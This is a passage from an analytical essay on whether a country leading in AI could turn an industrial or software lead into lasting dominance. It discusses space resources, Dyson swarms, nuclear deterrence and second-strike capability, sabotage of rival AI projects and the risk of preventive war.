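
To reach half, an American leader starting with 26% would need its industry to double about every four months, while a small country starting with 1% would need a doubling every four weeks. Binder's estimate of one to two years supports Davidson, but it leaves out new technology, and Kokotajlo's argument is about the technology superintelligence could invent.

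Several kinds of evidence could help settle this:

- **Returns to software research.** Davidson and his co-authors cite an estimate that doubling the research effort doubles software efficiency 1.2 times, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If laboratories found that this number was falling towards 1 as AI took over their research, an early slowdown would become more likely.
- **The delay between design and production.** If AI can design an excellent robot in a day but a factory still needs two years to make it in large numbers, industry will lag far behind software. A sharp fall in the time needed to build factories would support Kokotajlo.
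- **The state of robotics when AI takes over AI research.** Davidson thinks a very fast industrial explosion is more plausible if the software explosion comes late, because robots will have had longer to improve.

The last point makes the recent forecasts by Lifland and colleagues a problem for Kokotajlo's argument. If AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027, few capable robots will exist at that point. On current evidence, a gap between the two explosions looks more likely than an overlap, though neither explosion has happened.

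If there is a gap, the country that wins the software race might lose the industrial one. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen first in the United States, which has most of the chips. They think an explosion that required new factories and mines would be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states, which can expand their industry quickly. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses whether a country could lose the race to AGI and still dominate industry.

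### Claiming the sun's energy

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. An industry that doubled every year would reach that limit in about 17 years. Using all of the sun's energy would allow production to grow another billionfold, because only about a billionth of that energy reaches Earth. A country that collected a thousandth of the sun's output would have about a million times as much energy as reaches Earth.

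Nobody owns this energy yet. Davidson argues in an article for Forethought that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming it. Suppose superior technology gives the United States 90% of world output. If technology then reaches its limit, other countries will catch up and the American share of output will fall. But if countries claimed space resources in proportion to their output while the United States was still ahead, it will keep 90% of those resources after losing its lead.

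Proportional claims preserve a lead without enlarging it, so each power's share depends heavily on when space is divided. In the example at the start, the leader has 98% of the two powers' combined capability when it reaches the ceiling, 89% three months later and half after six months. The leader would want to divide space immediately, and the follower would want to wait.

A race in which everyone keeps whatever they reach first could enlarge the lead. On Earth, each country can grow until it has used up its own resources, so a late starter may eventually catch up. In a race for the sun's energy, all countries draw on the same supply, so a late starter may find most of it taken. Suppose two countries start with the same number of solar collectors and double them every year, but one starts three years earlier. Once all the sunlight is being collected, that country has eight-ninths of it,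 and the other can't grow further.

Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world output could get more than 90% of the solar system's resources this way. It would need a head start of about 2.6 doubling times if countries invest in proportion to their output and grow equally fast. That is about two and a half years if collectors double every year, but less than three months if they double every month. Davidson doesn't claim to know whether such a race would happen.

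*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that expanding into space would heavily favour the first mover. Its example is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the sun, built with material mined from asteroids. Each collector powers the construction of more. In the post's model, the first mover's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years. A rival that noticed only then would have to invest $40 billion to match an original investment of $500 million.

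Catching up may be easier than that comparison suggests, because a rival's own economy would also have grown during those four years. One commenter argued that a long head start was unlikely anyway, because anyone who could build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and no country with that technology would wait a year while its competitors grew. The post suggests that the first mover might hide its swarm behind an ordinary asteroid-mining business, but gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and not for long.

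The first mover might not keep the sunlight, either. According to the post, anyone can block a rival's collectors by building closer to the sun, up to the point where the equipment can't withstand the heat. A latecomer with more heat-resistant materials could therefore take energy from the first mover.

Davidson, commenting on the post, doubted that the race in space would matter much. He guessed that Earth had enough room for growth that one actor could gain a decisive advantage before anyone needed to leave.

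### How soon could anyone build industry in space?

All of this requires factories in space that can build more factories, and nobody has built one. Estimates of how long a Dyson swarm would take are speculative. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that taking apart the planet Mercury for materials would take about 36 years, assuming each collector took five years to build. The guess in the Effective Altruism Forum post is 20 to 60 years. A commenter replied that a million tonnes of equipment could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years if it doubled every month, ignoring problems such as waste heat.

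We have better evidence about the cost of reaching orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the current launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram. It estimates that data centres in orbit would cost about as much as those on the ground if that price fell to around $100 per kilogram. Reaching that price depends on SpaceX's Starship, a rocket designed to be fully reusable. By early 2026 SpaceX had flown a Starship booster twice but had not recovered and reflown the upper stage.

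Forethought thinks orbital data centres could become competitive within three to five years if Starship's development stays on track. Google is more cautious, and one of its papers suggests that launch prices could fall below about $200 per kilogram in the mid-2030s, according to *The $200/kg Threshold*.

Even Forethought's fast scenario reaches at most 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit by the end of 2030. Collecting as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth would take about 21 more doublings, which is 21 years at one doubling a year or less than two years at one a month. These forecasts assume that AI doesn't transform the economy first, and AI that could design better rockets and robots might speed everything up. Unless the speedup were enormous, a six-month lead in software would disappear long before the leader could collect much of the sun's energy, so the leader would need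 a more durable advantage in industry or in access to space.

The United States may soon have the second of these. In a podcast episode that Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) summarises, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. Forethought's report on data centres puts competitors three to five years behind, and the first flight of China's comparable rocket, the Long March 9, in 2030 or later. An early start in space would also give American companies the best orbits and more practice. Once they could make things from materials already in space, they would need to launch less. These advantages could matter even if China pulled ahead in industry on Earth.

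### Would law or rivals prevent it?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls space the province of all mankind and forbids countries to claim sovereignty over any part of it. According to The Space Review, the treaty dates from a time when only states were expected to operate in space. But a country or company might not need sovereignty if it could use the resources. American law lets companies mine asteroids, and so do the Artemis Accords, principles for space exploration that the United States drew up with its partners.

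The Effective Altruism Forum post goes further and says that seizing power with a Dyson swarm is currently legal. Its example is the Parker Solar Probe, which already collects energy near the sun without legal trouble. But one probe running its own instruments is a weak precedent for taking most of the sun's light, and governments could write new rules once somebody seemed likely to try.

Any agreement would have to choose how to divide the resources. In the epilogue of the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, people's wealth before AGI determines their permanent property rights in space. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that we should not accept this as the default. The United States would get about 26% of space if it were divided by current output, but only about 4% if it were divided by population.

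The parties would also need a way to enforce the agreement. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses putting a superintelligent guard on every spacecraft sent to another star, to stop the colonists from seizing what belongs to others. The distances would make it impossible to punish them afterwards. This idea is far more speculative than anything about rockets or asteroid mining.

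Davidson thinks countries that had fallen behind could try to get into space by selling materials and taxing foreign-owned factories, then spending the money on AI and spacecraft. Kokotajlo replies that a leader with the only superintelligence would keep its best technology for itself and wouldn't sell anything that let its customers compete with it in space. That holds only while the leader has no close competitor. If software stops improving first, as Davidson expects, the followers will soon have AI that can design spacecraft.

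Rivals could also resist by force, or try to negotiate before the leader got too far ahead. Davidson suggests that the leader might win their consent by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. Rivals would probably get better terms early on, when neither side could be sure who would end up ahead.

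## Could rivals still resist a much larger economy?

A country could produce nearly all of the world's output and still be unable to dominate a poor state with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised this objection to Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world. The American economy is about 15 times Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, but the United States can dominate neither, because both could respond with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy doubts that an even larger American economy would change this.

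Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to defend itself depended mostly on the size and quality of the army it could afford. Now a poor state can deter a rich one if it can destroy a few of the rich one's cities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, say that contests between nuclear powers depend more on nerve than on strength. The side that cares more about the outcome, and will run a greater risk of nuclear war, tends to get its way.

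Nuclear deterrence protects a state's territory and government, because other states can believe the state would risk nuclear war to keep them. It does much less to protect a share of future growth. A country whose share of world output falls from 20% to 1%, or that watches a rival collect most of the sun's energy, may lose nothing it already has. Few would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over that, so the country could stay independent while becoming economically irrelevant.

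Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The other countries, more than 180 of them, would have to rely on an ally's promises or build nuclear weapons of their own. A leader that could dominate only these countries would not have a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition, but it could still dominate most of the world's countries.

### What would it take to remove a nuclear deterrent?

Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Lalwani describes three ways to remove a rival's second-strike capability: destroying all its weapons before it can launch them, disabling the systems that carry its orders, or shooting down whatever it launches.

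Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because they can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. Winter-Levy expects finding submarines to remain very difficult, because watching even part of the ocean continuously would take an enormous number of underwater drones. The defender could also jam the sensors or confuse them by playing recordings of submarines. But between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic.

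OpenAI gives an example of how AI might create another such period. If AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. But the example speeds up only detection, and AI might improve decoys and make submarines quieter just as quickly.

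Russia and China's mobile missile launchers, which are mounted on large trucks, look more vulnerable. Finding them means searching huge numbers of images for a known pattern, and AI is good at that. In a hypothetical example, a launcher travelling at 60 km an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite last photographed it. Cutting the delay to five minutes would shrink the area to about 80 square kilometres. The defender could quadruple the area by doubling the launchers' speed, and could also hang nets over roads or build decoys, neither of which requires good AI.

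Missile defence has to stop warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That is about 0.6% of current American output each year. For an economy ten times as large, it would be only about 0.06%, so growth could weaken the smallest deterrents first. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop Russia's long-range nuclear torpedo or a smuggled bomb.

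Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks on command systems are the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, and the hardest to assess. They might delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for submarines and launchers. But cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically.

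### How certain would an attacker have to be?

Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers and 10 submarines, and AI gives the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all of them is

0.99^110 ≈ 33%.

The attacker would need a 99.99% chance of success against each target to have a 99% chance of complete success. Missing even one submarine could be disastrous, because it can carry as many as 200 warheads.

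The chances wouldn't be independent, because a new sensor might find every submarine, or an unnoticed countermeasure might hide them all. Complete success could therefore be much more likely than 33%, but it would depend entirely on the attacker's method working, and the attacker couldn't rehearse against the real targets. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to identify where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

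An attacker might settle for less than complete success. If a rival has N weapons, the attacker destroys a fraction k of them on the ground, and its defences stop a fraction d of the rest, then

N(1 − k)(1 − d)

weapons get through. With 300 weapons, k at 95% and d at 80%, three do. If the rival doubles its arsenal and the attacker's success rates stay the same, six do.

Strategists disagree about how much it matters if a country can destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave the stakes unchanged. Most academics agree, because a handful of nuclear explosions would be catastrophic. American policy has long followed a different theory, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader that accepted this theory might threaten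 war long before it could completely remove a rival's deterrent.

A state that is able to attack may still choose not to. When the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it didn't attack the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate it.

### Could cheaper engineering change the balance?

Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that deterrence has survived mainly because defeating it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the side building missiles. By the mid-2030s, AI could automate the engineering of military hardware and cut its cost by 90%. The leading actor could then afford large networks of surveillance satellites, underwater drones and thousands of interceptors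 in orbit.

Pimpale supports this with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and administration, which are mostly mental work, make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending. If AI made all of that work free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper parts and production. Pimpale thinks cheaper parts are realistic because much of their price, too, covers engineering and testing.

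Even a tenfold reduction would leave the $10 million interceptor at $1 million, the same price as the missile. In Pimpale's example of how the advantage could reverse, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000, while the missile's price stays the same. But a rival with AI only six months behind could make its own missiles and decoys cheaper too, so the reversal depends on the leader having much better AI for years.

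Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That could weaken leaders' moral objections to launching one, but greater accuracy would not help the attacker find every submarine.

### Would an extreme economic lead solve the problem?

Davidson accepted that leaving out nuclear weapons was an oversight. He replied that a country with a massive economic lead would also gain a massive technological lead, which would probably let it remove its rivals' second-strike capability at some point. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar claim. He suggests that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile after an industrial explosion.

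A larger economy could help the leader defend against missiles, even if interceptors don't get any cheaper. If an interceptor costs ten times as much as a missile, a leader whose economy is ten times as large as its rivals' combined can buy one interceptor for each of their missiles by spending the same share of its output as they do.

But it would take the leader a long time to get that far ahead. Suppose it starts with 60% of world output, exchanges nothing with the other countries, and grows at a rate proportional to its size, as they do. If its first doubling takes four years, its share rises like this:

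| Leader's share of world output | 60% | 67% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the start | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 | just under 8 |

The leader takes about seven and a half years to become ten times as large as everyone else combined. Until then, its rivals can add launchers, submarines and decoys. After that, the gap widens so fast that they have only months left to respond. Davidson's reply is therefore reasonable about the end of the process, but it doesn't show that the leader could reach that point safely.

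A lead in software could come much sooner, but the leader would still have to build the satellites and interceptors. If that took three years and a rival's AI was six months behind, the rival would spend the last two and a half years of construction with AI at least as good as the leader's had been at the start. To avoid this, the leader would have to hold the rival back or find an approach that needed little new hardware.

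Winter-Levy thinks the possibility that a state might suddenly get much better at interpreting data it already collects, without its rivals noticing, deserves attention. Rivals would notice if it filled the oceans with sensors or built a huge missile shield. The most dangerous improvement in a gradual takeoff may therefore be a software improvement that leaves no visible trace, though it would probably threaten mobile launchers more than submarines.

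A reader of Davidson's article suggested that fifty years after a software explosion, a leader might have so many people and factories in space that a nuclear attack on Earth would no longer deter it. That may be right, but rivals could still threaten the leader's cities during the decades it spent moving into space.

### Could the other countries combine against the leader?

If both sides are equally good at growing, an economic coalition needs more than half of world output to outgrow the leader. A military coalition can be much smaller if its members have nuclear weapons, although a country's promise to risk its own cities for an ally is less credible than a promise to defend itself.

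Kokotajlo doubts that a grand coalition to share AI research would succeed. He expects a large one to leak its secrets to the leader, and he points out that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could usually overpower the strongest if they united, but they rarely do. He expects some projects to form alliances instead, leaving two or three groups of almost equal strength. In that case, no single actor would be dominant.

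Christiano replied that a coalition could look much like the ordinary world economy. He expected a project that refuses to sell to fall behind the companies that trade with each other. If so, nobody would need to organise a campaign against it, sign a treaty or give a few executives control of all the secrets.

Christiano's coalition works against a leader that won't trade, but not against one that sells AI services and keeps its methods secret. Each customer would have good reason to keep buying, even if they would all be safer stopping together. Another commenter doubted that the world economy would keep its present structure after growing a hundredfold, because a few AI and chip companies might grow far more than the rest. The coalition is therefore strongest early on, when the leader still needs many suppliers and customers.

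### Could rivals sabotage the leading project?

Rivals might prefer to stop the leader's AI before it became a military threat. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence based on sabotage. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build superintelligence, others would disrupt the project, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with missile strikes on its data centres. The threat of this response is meant to deter any state from trying.

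Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proposal deserves further study but find several weaknesses. Destroying a data centre doesn't stop researchers elsewhere from improving algorithms and chips, so the delay would be temporary. If later projects needed less computing power or spread it over many sites, there might eventually be no large target to hit. Better security could also block milder kinds of sabotage, leaving missile strikes as the only option. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to the intended target.

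The threat also works only if the leader knows what would provoke an attack. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but there may be no agreed point at which an AI becomes too capable. A state might attack a data centre because it wrongly thought a dangerous project was inside, or start a project without realising that its rivals would fight to stop it. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) cites as an example of the hype about military AI the idea that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

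A rival that could break into a laboratory to sabotage a model might do better to steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at about level two or three on a scale where level five means a company can withstand the most determined attacks by powerful states. Theft would narrow the gap without an act of war, and the victim might not notice. Sabotage makes more sense for a state that couldn't make good use of a stolen model, perhaps because it has too few chips.

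### Would they go to war to prevent it?

States have sometimes started wars because they feared a rival would soon be too strong to resist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons why AI might not lead to such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Attacking data centres may not end an AI programme. And because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

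They don't find these reasons conclusive. The United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very rapidly. AI progress is harder to measure than numbers of planes or missiles, so both sides might overestimate their chances of winning. The race also increases the risk of a war over Taiwan and its chip factories.

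According to SLDinfo, if AI brings gradual gains, a country that is behind loses more by fighting than by falling a little further behind. But if AI brings an abrupt and decisive gain, that country may feel it must strike at once or accept permanent inferiority.

Gradual progress could therefore prevent a war at every stage and still leave the follower helpless. Suppose a war would destroy half of what the follower values, while each new generation of the leader's AI would take 5% of what the follower has left. The follower would lose less by accepting any single generation than by fighting. After 14 generations, though, it would have lost more than half, and by then it may no longer be able to fight effectively. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest a similar pattern for AI itself, in which no single improvement gives the leader a decisive advantage but being 15 levels ahead does.

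A government that looked ahead would compare the war with the whole series of losses. It would also have to be confident that neither countermeasures nor a slowdown in AI would prevent the later losses. Waiting a little longer would usually look sensible. In the example of the growing economy, a rival that waited until the leader had 75% of world output would have used up three-quarters of its time.

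The leader could try to make waiting safer for its rivals by promising not to use its future power. In Aschenbrenner's version of this deal, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the leader would stay out of its rivals' affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted limits on developing it themselves. But Aschenbrenner would have the leader offer this deal only once it was clearly going to win, when its rivals would be least able to enforce it. An earlier treaty would be easier to enforce, but Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign one that benefited only its rivals.

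Rivals can respond without starting a war. Early warning is probably most useful to a state that wants to protect its own deterrent. The state can build more launchers, make its submarines quieter and keep its command systems off vulnerable networks without waiting for proof that the leader is about to dominate. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures against a disarming strike. Winter-Levy considers it crucial whether states can adapt as fast as AI threatens their weapons. If they can't, they face a dangerous period even in a gradual takeoff.

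Adapting can also make an accidental war more likely. Mobile launchers crash more often when they drive faster. Governments that fear losing contact with their forces may let junior officers decide when to launch, or plan to launch as soon as their sensors report an attack. These precautions might preserve a deterrent for years, but they would make a false alarm much more dangerous.
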